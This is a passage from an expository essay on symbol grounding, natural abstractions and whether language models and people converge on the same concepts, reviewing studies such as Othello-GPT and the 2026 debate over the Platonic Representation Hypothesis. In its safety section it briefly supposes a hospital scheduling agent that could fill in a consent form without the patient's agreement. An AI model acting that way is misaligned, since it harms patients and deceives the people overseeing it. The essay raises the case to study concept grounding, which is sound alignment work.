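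The 2018 theorem applies to learners that see only a person's behaviour, and it could help to look inside the person as well. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. A player called Alice (not the Alice above) holds a hand that only four tens could beat, but her opponent Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want Bob's money and expect to win because her cards are so strong. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and expect to lose because his confidence suggests he has the tens. Opposite goals would lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, one could read the code and see whether she calls when her estimate of winning is above one half or below it. But this works only if the variable labelled "probability of winning" really stands for the probability of winning, which is the symbol grounding problem again, applied to Alice's internal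 variables. The optimistic theorem might help here. If the quantities in a brain or a network are close to natural latents, other learners have a principled way of matching them to quantities in the world. Somebody would still have to assume that a player who calls when she expects to win wants to win, but few people would object to that.

Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents theorem covers only part of concept extrapolation. A reader of Armstrong's work on splintering pointed out that the work conflates two events. A system can revise its own model, as physicists did when they moved from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's. Or the world can change while the system's model stays the same, as when a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs is shown its first white cat. The theorem applies to the first event: if an old theory predicted some observations correctly and a new theory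 explains the same observations, natural latents of the old theory carry over to the new one. It doesn't cover the second, because it assumes that both learners agree on the probabilities of everything in question, and in the second event those probabilities change.

Medicine changed such probabilities when it made it possible for a stopped heart and a dead brain to occur separately. Until then, either one was enough to establish that a person had died. In the terms of *Natural Latents*, this kind of splintering is a loss of redundancy, and two learners may then have no natural latent left to share.

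The pessimistic theorem applies to an AI that has to infer goals from behaviour with only a general preference for simplicity to guide it. Current language models have more to go on, because their training text is full of people explaining one another's motives and their developers choose which answers to reward. The theorem would apply with more force to a system that learned mainly from recordings of what people do.

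The optimistic theorem assumes that an AI and a person make nearly the same predictions about the same two parts of the world, and that their concepts account for everything connecting those parts. That is plausible for temperature. Wentworth and Lorell's other examples are dice, coins, the colour of a bicycle and random processes with a slowly changing component, none of which is a value. "Flourishing" looks like a poor candidate by their redundancy test. It would require that a person's health alone, or their friendships alone, be enough to determine whether they are flourishing, and plenty of people flourish in poor health.

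## Whether words learned from text refer to the world

A person and a language model start out less alike than the two learners in the natural latents theorem, because the person has encountered dogs, while a model trained only on text has processed only sentences about them. We therefore have to ask whether the model's concept of a dog is about dogs at all, or only about the word "dog" and the words that tend to appear near it, before we ask whether it matches ours.

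A test of whether a model's words refer to the world can easily measure something else. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) told 13 language models about an invented object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The models had to make up a story about it, imagine its emotions and explain how its warmth related to its absorption of light. Oka marked the answers out of 60 for qualities such as coherence and originality, and several commercial models did consistently well. Because klubens don't exist, a model could score 60 without any of its words referring to anything. The test measures how well a model reasons from a description, which is a useful ability but doesn't show that its words refer to the world.

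### A dictionary, an octopus and some photographs

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) discussed programs that manipulate symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up an unknown word leads only to other unknown words, never to what any of them means. Harnad thought this was difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since cryptologists decipher ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. He thought it was impossible for someone with no language at all.

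Harnad proposed attaching a basic set of words to the senses. A system would learn, from the shapes that horses project onto its sensors, which features distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" would name the things with those features. He expected neural networks to be good at finding these features. The system could then learn more words from descriptions. Once it had learned "horse" and "stripes", the sentence "a zebra is a striped horse" would be enough for it to recognise the first zebra it saw.

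Thirty years later, text-only language models seemed to be in the position of the learner with no first language. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and they took that intent to be about something outside language. They argued that a system that sees only expressions cannot learn what speakers intend by them, however much text it is given.

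In Bender and Koller's best-known example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by undersea telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at statistics but knows no English and has never seen the islands. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways itself. It handles small talk well, but when she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help her. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

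The story combines a prediction with a definition of meaning. The prediction that the octopus will eventually be found out has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models already gave plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, so they retold the story with a castaway who may never notice the switch. Under the definition, even an octopus that was never found out would mean nothing by its messages. No performance could refute this, so the definition gives a designer no reason to expect any particular failure.

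Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than people often assume, because it covers only systems trained solely to predict strings. They accepted that a reading comprehension dataset contains more than linguistic form, and that a suitably equipped learner could get some of Java's meaning from code paired with unit tests, which specify the code's expected output. Today's chatbots fall outside the argument as stated, because developers fine-tune them on human judgements and often train them on images too.

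Another of their examples is relevant to pure text prediction. They imagined a model that had studied a lot of English and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and was then asked how many dogs in a picture were jumping. They called the test ridiculous because the training data lacked the link between words and pictures. But *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers matched words to categories of images far more often than chance, without any paired examples. The researchers used only the similar patterns inside the two collections, so some of the link was in the unpaired data.

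### What an unreadable encyclopaedia contains

Armstrong's encyclopaedia in Linear A helps to explain how this is possible. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* compares it with a randomly generated text that contains just as much information in the technical sense. A short bilingual text is enough to decipher the encyclopaedia because its author and reader know the same world, so the bilingual text only has to match up their vocabularies. A key to the random text would have to be enormous because it would have to supply all the facts itself. A text written by someone who knows the world therefore differs from noise even if the reader can't understand any of it.

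Word statistics can also partly substitute for the bilingual text. Armstrong borrows the word "gavagai" from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who used it to argue that a linguist can't be sure what a foreign word refers to. Suppose "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and another unknown word, "snark", probably means "fur". If snark is nearly always present when gavagai is, then "gavagai" probably means "rabbit", and if snark is nearly always absent, it probably means "cooked meal".

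The evidence can build up quickly. Suppose three in ten sentences about rabbits mention fur, but only one in a hundred sentences about meals does. A reader who starts out undecided between "rabbit" and "meal" and finds "snark" in three of ten sentences about gavagai should then favour "rabbit" by more than 2,000 to 1. But this calculation assumes the reader already knows that "snark" means "fur". A reader who knows none of the words has to guess the whole vocabulary at once, and some guesses may fit equally well. For example, swapping "left" and "right" throughout a language would preserve most of the relations between its words.

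Another ambiguity matters more for concept extrapolation. Someone who has only ever seen white rabbits might use "gavagai" to mean "white rabbit", or to mean "rabbit" while separately believing that all rabbits are white. Armstrong points out that both meanings lead to the same behaviour in every situation the person has met. They diverge when a brown rabbit appears. We can therefore learn from familiar cases that a word refers to something rabbit-like without learning which unfamiliar cases it covers.

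Armstrong also proposes a formal definition of when one agent's symbol is grounded for another. Let an observer try to interpret the agent's symbol, and call that interpretation *a*. Let *b* be one of the observer's own features, *h* everything the observer has seen, and *Q* the observer's probabilities. The symbol is perfectly grounded for the observer if there is some *b* such that

*Q*(*a* = *n* | *h*) = *Q*(*b* = *n* | *h*)

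for every value *n* and every possible history *h*. If the symbol is the agent's count of the people in a room, the observer would have to expect the agent's count to match the true number whatever had happened. That is far too strict. The observer should trust the agent's count when the agent is in the room and the observer isn't, and should usually trust their own when the positions are reversed. A convincing humanlike robot in poor light might mislead the agent even when it is in the room. Armstrong therefore replaces the question "are these symbols well grounded?" with "what are they grounded as, and in what contexts?"

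Armstrong describes an agent that feels fear and disgust together only when it gets cold. An observer can treat the combination as a symbol for "cold" and use it to predict the temperature correctly, even though the agent has no concept of cold. A researcher looking for concepts inside a model might likewise find a signal that tracks harm, even though the model has no concept of harm. The signal would be reliable only until something else produced it. In 2020, Armstrong thought the symbols of the GPT models were almost certainly ungrounded.

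### Five meanings of "grounding"

Part of the disagreement arises because "grounding" has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière found five in the literature. Referential grounding connects a system's representation of a word, for example "dog", to actual dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to the system's representations of how dogs look and sound. Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry". In communicative grounding, two speakers make sure they are using the word in the same way. Epistemic grounding links the word to a store of facts about dogs.

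"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, answers Harnad's question of how symbols get their meaning. Harnad's own solution, sensorimotor grounding, connects one representation to another inside the same system, such as the word "dog" to an image of a dog. This doesn't explain how the image is about dogs, and connecting the word to a list of facts about dogs leaves the same gap. The paper calls this the vector grounding problem because language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, where older AI programs used discrete symbols.

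In a 2026 summary of the finished paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from mainstream theories of how brains represent things. The first is that an internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes. The second, which excludes accidental correlations, is that evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

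They think text satisfies the first condition because the people who wrote it live in the world. Most people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through other people's reports, though a text-only model learns everything this way. For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning. When trainers reward accurate answers, the model keeps internal states that carry correct information about, for example, uranium, because those states help it say true things about uranium, and whether those things are true depends on uranium itself. They argue more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games.

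On this account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to the world. A model with image input might represent only patterns of pixels if nothing in its training selected for more. Recent robot models are a better case for reference, because their training rewards internal states that help the robot change its surroundings in the intended way.

### Grounding on loan

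Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reject this conclusion in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, arguing that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. People connected words to things by seeing snow, grasping cups and answering to one another for what they said. Their writing preserves those connections, and a model trained on it picks up patterns that reflect the world. But according to Floridi and colleagues, the model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that it is.

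They represent this with a diagram of two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, a well-informed person consults reliable writing and interprets it. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. People also have an arrow that runs straight from them to the world, which stands for experience, and the model's route never includes it. The model is sound on a question when

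*P*_AI ⊆ *P*_human,

that is, when every claim in its answer is one that the human route would also have supported. Any extra claim is a hallucination. Air Canada's chatbot, for instance, told a customer that he could claim a bereavement refund in a way that the airline's actual policy did not allow. Floridi and colleagues conclude that such failures are part of the architecture, since the model has no independent access to the world against which to check a plausible sentence.

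Oddly, a model that worked out something true and new would count as hallucinating under this definition, because the human set contains only what people could get from existing reliable content. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that a hallucination may be true by another standard, but they treat this as an accident. The problem appears in their own example of a customer-service bot for the payments company Klarna. The bot wrote correct Python code for a user, but this counts as the same kind of failure as Air Canada's invented refund because Klarna's documents didn't cover Python.

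The argument also seems to rule out meaning in human brains. Floridi and colleagues extend it to robots and to models that take images, arguing that pixels and sensor readings are still representations. But a human brain receives only electrical and chemical signals from the eyes and skin, and one reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary asked how those signals acquire meaning. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have experience and take responsibility for their claims. That may be a real difference, but it concerns consciousness and social standing, and we can't use it alone to predict when a model will misidentify a dog.

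Several replies from 2026 accept that models borrow reference from human speakers but dispute what follows from this. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) builds on earlier work by Mandelkern and Linzen, who argued that a model's inputs are strings with a history of use. Somebody born in 1990 can refer to Napoleon because a chain of speakers leads back to people who knew him, and a model's training text belongs to the same chain. Rhee thinks this is correct but incomplete, because a history of use doesn't explain how a model tells Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. In Rhee's view, that takes a profile of associations, distinctions and corrections, which training turns into numerical relations inside the model. Rhee claims only that models have a derivative form of reference, without human understanding.

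Ramidi and Scharp emphasize causes more. Like the commenter who answered Armstrong in 2023, they hold that patterns among things cause the patterns among words. They suggest that grounding may require only the right patterns with the right causes, though they admit they don't work this out in detail. Their discussion of dragons shows why the causes have to matter more than the patterns. Dragons don't exist, yet "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, as neatly placed as any word for a real animal.

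Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a simpler doubt about Coelho Mollo and Millière's approach, which is that the models might be just as successful without referential grounding. If so, their success is not evidence of referential grounding, and one has to look at what happens inside them.

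### Colours, directions and a board game

Early studies used small domains whose structure researchers already knew. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' arrangement of colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The two matched imperfectly but better than chance, so the models had learned part of the layout of colour from text alone.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then tried something close to Armstrong's bilingual text. They typed out small grids with one marked position, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a few examples of which positions counted as "left", and asked about related words such as "right". They did the same for colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue. Small models did poorly, but the largest GPT-3 could often apply words for which it had been shown no examples. To check that it wasn't just recalling the usual codes, they also rotated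 the scheme, so that every word referred to a new position or colour but kept its relations to the others. The model could still do the task, but did much worse when they scrambled the words at random. It had evidently learned from text how the words related to each other, and needed only a few examples to connect them to particular positions or colours.

These experiments tested models' answers, but in 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues looked inside a model they had trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from the names of the squares already played, such as "D3". Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal.

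To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small separate networks that predict a fact from a model's internal activity. These probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. The best were wrong about 1.7% of the time, while similar probes on an untrained model were wrong about a quarter of the time. Successful probing shows only that the information is present, so the researchers also tested whether the model used it. They altered the activity until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour, and the model's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Neel Nanda later found that the model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and that a much simpler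 probe works when it classifies them that way.

Othello-GPT is good evidence that next-word prediction can produce internal states that track hidden facts and guide what a model does. It is weaker evidence about models trained on English. Othello has exact rules and 64 squares, and a complete list of moves determines the position on the board, but what people write about dogs does not determine what dogs are like.

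### Where the link forms inside a model

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) came closer to studying ordinary words. It used transcripts of adults talking with small children, with annotators' notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. Each word had two unrelated code numbers, one for scene notes and one for speech. At the start, therefore, nothing in the model tied the "book" in the notes more closely to the spoken "book" than to the spoken "horse".

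Wu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on next-word prediction and tested them on 100 common nouns. In a typical test, a scene note mentions that a child asked for a new book, the child then says "I love this", and the model predicts the next word. The researchers measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book", the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. They compared this with its surprisal after a note about a toy or another mismatched noun. The matching note made "book" less surprising, and the gap grew during training.

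The models may have learned more than which codes turned up together. Counts of those pairings explained much of the variation in the gap from word to word early in training, but they explained less later, while the gap kept growing. The effect appeared in transformers, the design behind most current language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It hardly appeared in LSTMs, an older design that has to compress all the earlier text into a running summary.

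Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. In a 12-layer model, on average about seven heads carried information from the noun in the scene note to the point where the model was about to produce the spoken word. These heads were mostly around the seventh and eighth layers. Switching them off raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62. If surprisal was measured in natural logarithms, as it usually is, the typical probability of the right word fell by more than half. Switching off the same number of random heads barely changed the average surprisal, which was then 4.76.

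Scene notes are themselves text that somebody wrote, so this experiment shows symbols becoming attached to other symbols. Wu and colleagues accept that it can be described that way. They therefore repeated it with photographs, using a vision system that had never learned from text to convert them into numbers. The gap appeared again but was somewhat smaller. Switching off about 34 of the relevant heads raised surprisal to 8.96, compared with 8.11 when random heads were switched off and 7.69 for the intact model. On the same assumption about logarithms, 7.69 corresponds to a probability of about one in 2,200, so the photograph made the right word more likely but was far from enough to make this weak model name what was there. Wu and colleagues found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA, a full-sized model that takes images, but did not systematically test the effect of switching them off.

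Floridi and colleagues argue that the model in this study has only connected two representations, not a word to the world, because a cluster of pixels is itself a representation. No experiment on a model's internals could meet their standard. By Armstrong's standard, however, Wu and colleagues have found what the symbol "book" is grounded as in one narrow context, and which parts of the model ground it.

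### Good predictions from the wrong physics

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave a strong reason not to infer too much from a model's accurate predictions. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits from a very large number of solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. All such orbits follow from masses and distances under Newton's law of gravity, so one might infer from the model's accuracy that it had learned something like that law.

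They tested this by fine-tuning the model to output the force on a planet. A model that already represented Newtonian mechanics should have learned this easily, because force connects the masses to the motion, but this one did badly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its answers, they got one that made no physical sense, and a different one when they used another sample of solar systems. The model seems to have relied on many local rules that predicted orbits and nothing else. Kepler's laws likewise predict orbits without any concept of force, whereas people could apply Newton's laws to tides and cannonballs too.

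Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models of Othello. When they fine-tuned these models to reconstruct the board, the result was often a wrong board that allowed the same legal next moves. That makes sense for models trained only to predict legal moves. Li and colleagues had shown that an Othello model contained information about the board and that this information affected its predictions. Both findings can be true, because a model can contain information without building on it when it learns a new task.

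The network in the orbit experiment had seen only coordinates and had never read an explanation of gravity, so the experiment is a harsh test of what text can teach. But Vafa and colleagues also gave the same kind of problem to leading language models of the time, which could certainly have recited Newton's law. The prompt included some of the true forces, yet the formulas that fitted the models' answers were wrong too. Later models may well do better, but the experiment shows that a model that can state a concept may still fail to apply it to unlabelled data.

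### The grounding that safety needs

Suppose a hospital has an AI agent schedule procedures and tells it never to go ahead without the patient's consent. Floridi and colleagues would say the agent's word "consent" has only borrowed meaning, while Coelho Mollo and Millière might say it refers to consent. They could hold these views and still agree on everything the agent will ever do, so the hospital doesn't have to settle their dispute. It does have to know whether, in the situations where the agent acts, the internal state behind "consent" tracks the patient's agreement or the presence of a signed form on file. The two nearly always go together, but a patient under heavy sedation can sign a form without really agreeing, and an agent that can fill in forms could produce one without the patient's agreement.

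Current models very probably have this practical kind of grounding for ordinary concepts, such as dogs, books, colours and directions, in familiar contexts. Small text-only models already had some of it, and current models have also been trained on images and human feedback. The borrowed-grounding argument hardly counts against this, since Floridi and colleagues agree that models' outputs often match what well-informed people would say.

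"Harm" and "consent" are harder to judge. People have written a great deal about both, including the awkward cases, so the meaning a model borrows from them should be rich. It will probably recognise that a sedated patient's signature isn't consent if somebody describes the sedation. But the probing evidence doesn't cover such words. Wu and colleagues used nouns that toddlers know, and Li and colleagues could check every square against a real board. No instrument measures whether somebody has consented, so a researcher who wants to train a probe for consent has to use people's labels. The probe will then find whatever in the model matches those labels, including any mistakes the labellers share.

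Training has the same limitation. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state represents whatever it was selected for tracking. That works well for facts about uranium, which raters can look up. When raters judge whether a reply is harmful, training selects states that predict their verdicts, and the theory leaves open whether those states are about harm or about what raters notice and dislike. The two would differ when a harm is slow or hidden and no rater marks the reply down. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models' concepts are partly "alien" and divide up the world differently from ours, even though the text comes from humans. If so, a model's concept of harm could match ours across a very large number of conversations and still have a different boundary, just as the orbit model matched Newton's predictions of where the planets would be.

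Agents also have to recognise situations that nobody has described to them. A model answering a question is given words such as "sedated" or "frightened", but an agent may have only a database with a box ticked. It can have an excellent concept of consent and not realise that the box is wrong, just as it can know what a break-in is and misjudge whether the computer in front of it belongs to a real company. A useful test would include conflicting evidence and not mention consent. For example, a consent form could be signed while a nurse's note from the same hour records that the patient didn't know where she was. Whether the agent looks for the note, and what it does after reading it, would reveal more about what its word "consent" refers to than any definition it could give.

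## Whether different models arrive at the same concepts

If "dog" and "harm" are natural abstractions, capable learners should arrive at both concepts whatever their design and training data. Researchers can test this without settling what a model's words refer to, by giving two models the same items and checking whether both organise them in the same way. Agreement would support the solved-by-default view, because people learn from the same world as the models and would probably share whatever concepts the models have in common. Several groups spent much of 2026 arguing about how much models agree.

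### Comparing two models

A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of that input. To compare two models, researchers check whether inputs with similar lists in one model also have similar lists in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the 40th number in one model's list doesn't correspond to the 40th in the other's.

Suppose a vision model processes five photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each item, we write down the two nearest others:

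| Item | Nearest two, vision model | Nearest two, language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | wolf, poodle | poodle, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | husky, poodle | husky, sheep | 1 of 2 |
| Poodle | sheep, wolf | husky, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Sheep | poodle, wolf | wolf, husky | 1 of 2 |
| Lorry | sheep, poodle | sheep, wolf | 1 of 2 |

The poodle is nearest to the sheep in the vision model, perhaps because both are white and woolly, and nearest to the husky in the language model, because both are dogs. The models share six neighbours out of ten, so their neighbour overlap is 0.6. This is only slightly above the 0.5 that two unrelated models would score here on average, given by *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items with *k* neighbours each. The choice of items can also produce agreement. Both models place the lorry nearest to the sheep, but only because the set contains no other vehicle.

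Whole-space measures use the distances between all pairs of items. Five items make ten pairs, so one can measure how closely the ten distances in one model correlate with the ten in the other. The best-known such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses similarities instead of distances and mostly reflects large divisions, such as animals against vehicles. Two models can give every item the same neighbours even if the lorry is ten times as far from the animals in one as in the other. CKA usually detects that difference, but neighbour overlap doesn't.

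### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared vision models with separately trained language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The better the language model, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the images that the vision models represented as similar. They proposed that all sufficiently capable models are converging on one representation of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who thought that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms, because pictures and text would both be shadows of the same world. In support, they argued that large networks favour simple solutions, and that the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations will serve for all of them.

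The agreement was modest even then. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on the same 1,024 image-caption pairs. The overlap between the two models' sets of ten nearest neighbours averaged 0.135. Chance is about 0.01, so the models clearly have something in common. But on average, fewer than two of the ten images nearest to a given photograph had captions among the ten nearest to its caption.

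### The dispute of 2026

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that larger models can look more alike simply because they are larger. Larger models represent each item with more numbers, and when there are few items relative to the numbers representing each one, measures that compare whole representation spaces find some similarity even between random lists of numbers. Larger models also have more layers, which matters because Huh and colleagues had compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. The best match tends to be higher when there are more comparisons, even if there is no real similarity.

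Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the images and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. This gave them a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. They then rescaled the real score *s* to

(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ),

or to zero if *s* fell below τ. If shuffled captions can reach 0.5, a score of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2.

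After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of vision and language models, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

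In April Koepke and colleagues challenged the surviving finding, that vision and language models overlap in which items they place close together. They suspected that with only 1,024 items, the models shared many neighbours only because the set contained nothing more similar. When they searched for the same test items' neighbours among 15 million image-caption pairs, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With a single neighbour per item, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. For a photograph of a car, a vision model can now find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, was still between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets.

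Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend held for recent language models. Models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge didn't overlap more with DINOv2, but the trend partly held for tests closer to plain text prediction.

The October reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), argues that part of both effects comes from how the researchers measured agreement. When the set grows from 1,024 items to 15 million, an item's ten nearest neighbours go from being the closest 1% to the closest one in 1.5 million, so they are much nearer to it. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap stayed roughly level when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set.

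Koepke and colleagues had also found this stability, and had described the test with a fixed number of neighbours as increasingly fine-grained as the set grows. The two groups agree on most of the facts but differ over what failure at the fine scale means. Koepke and colleagues' interpretation seems stronger, at least against the hypothesis in its original form, because two identical representations would agree at every scale. In Shi and colleagues' own data, pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting points lost hardly any overlap as the set grew, while vision-language pairs lost most of theirs.

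Shi and colleagues have a stronger case against the February correction. The CKA score that shuffled data can reach depends on how many independent directions a layer's numbers vary in, and in some model families that score grows with model size faster than the real one does. Subtracting it can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, while in the Pythia family the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that whole-space convergence remains an open question. Two of the four families had only three sizes each, which is too few to establish a trend.

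In a more worrying side result, they found that normalising the numbers differently before comparing them turned the trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap in the BLOOMZ family from strongly positive to strongly negative. No single trend line in this literature should therefore be treated as strong evidence for either side.

In September, You, Jang and colleagues (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026) connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links. More capable models shared more of these links, even after calibration, so they argued that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and its rise with capability flattened. Shi and colleagues later found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the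 network shows less about convergence beyond local neighbourhoods than it seems to.

Vision and language models still agree on broad categories. A model trained on photographs and one trained on text will both put huskies near wolves and away from lorries, but they arrange the animals differently. Koepke and colleagues tested whether short captions explained the difference by writing longer ones, of up to 500 words per image. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between items, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Six language models agreed almost perfectly with one another (0.94 to 0.98) on how to order images within a category from their captions.

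Given that last result, we should be careful about treating agreement between models as independent evidence. Language models train on much of the same internet text, so their agreement may reflect their training data as much as the structure of the world. Vision models are a better check, and they agree with language models mainly at a coarse level. By the natural latents theorem, we should expect shared concepts only where two learners make nearly the same predictions about the same things, and a photograph and its caption don't support the same predictions about pose or lighting.

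### Whether better models are more like people

Cognitive scientists study human concepts with an odd-one-out task. A person sees three objects, perhaps a lion, a banjo and a car, and picks the one least like the other two. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects from more than 12,000 people. They used the choices to place the objects in a space where objects people treat as similar are close together.

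Models can answer the same kind of question in words. Ramidi and Scharp describe an encouraging study in which Du and colleagues built one space from ChatGPT-3.5's answers and another from an early Gemini model's. Both spaces strongly resembled the human one and had easily recognisable dimensions, such as whether something was related to animals.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on 128 objects, asking each model 35,000 questions. Model size correlated with similarity to people, but only at 0.45. Fine-tuning to follow instructions was the best predictor of human-like representations, and training on images brought no benefit. A later version of the study added GPT-5.4, which matched people less well than several open models with much lower benchmark scores.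 Even fastText, a small older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did notably well.

The effect of instruction tuning is hard to interpret because the data are models' answers to a prompt, and an untuned model might have the same concepts but be worse at answering. If tuning does change the concepts, that is another reason to count fine-tuning as part of the "ordinary training" that the solved-by-default view depends on.

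The human judgements that models are compared with aren't fixed either. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, a 2026 paper, notes that similarity has no single definition and that people's judgements of it depend on context. A husky is most like a wolf to a zoologist, but most like a poodle to somebody choosing a pet. A model that matches the average judgement of 12,000 people therefore doesn't necessarily match the judgements people make for any particular purpose.

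Comparisons with brain data are similarly mixed. Researchers typically record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, give the same text to a model, and test how well a simple formula can predict the brain activity from the model's internal numbers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 such studies that used functional MRI. Larger models tend to match brain activity better. But when one of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones that had equally long lists of internal numbers, most or all of the benefit of size disappeared. Another found that models reach nearly their best match after training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child.

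In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that as vision networks approached or passed human accuracy, their match to primate perception and brain responses levelled off on three benchmarks and in some cases got worse. They suggest that the networks have learned visual strategies that primates don't use.

The study closest to human values is *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026). Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from spoken stories on ten qualities. Hong and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of the storyteller and 22 listeners, and used the ratings to predict how the listeners' activity followed the storyteller's. Overall, the models' ratings predicted this about as well as the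 human ratings did. Larger models gave more human-like ratings on eight of the ten qualities, but the trend was not clear for emotion or animacy (how alive a thing seems). In the brain analysis, the largest gaps between model and human ratings were for those two qualities and for how social a word is.

Five models are too few to establish a general rule, and all five are several generations old. The raters also saw each word without the story around it. Still, emotion, social life and being alive are much closer to "flourishing" than size or location is, and the pattern is the opposite of what someone relying on scale would want.

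### Concepts that only machines have

A model can also have concepts that people lack. In her 2023 talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim of Google DeepMind pictured human and machine concepts as two partly overlapping circles. To show how hard it is to explain a concept to someone who lacks it, she used the Korean word *jeong*, a non-romantic attachment that grows slowly and is stronger than liking but weaker than love. Explaining it properly requires explaining much of Korean culture. People from different cultures at least have families and want to survive, but a machine shares neither trait with them. Kim warned that people may care about something for which the machine has no concept, and that the machine may act on a concept people can't recognise. She expects unwelcome surprises to come from the latter.

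Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because the result of a game shows who was right. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Earlier researchers had still found human chess concepts inside it, which counts in favour of natural abstractions. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't have.

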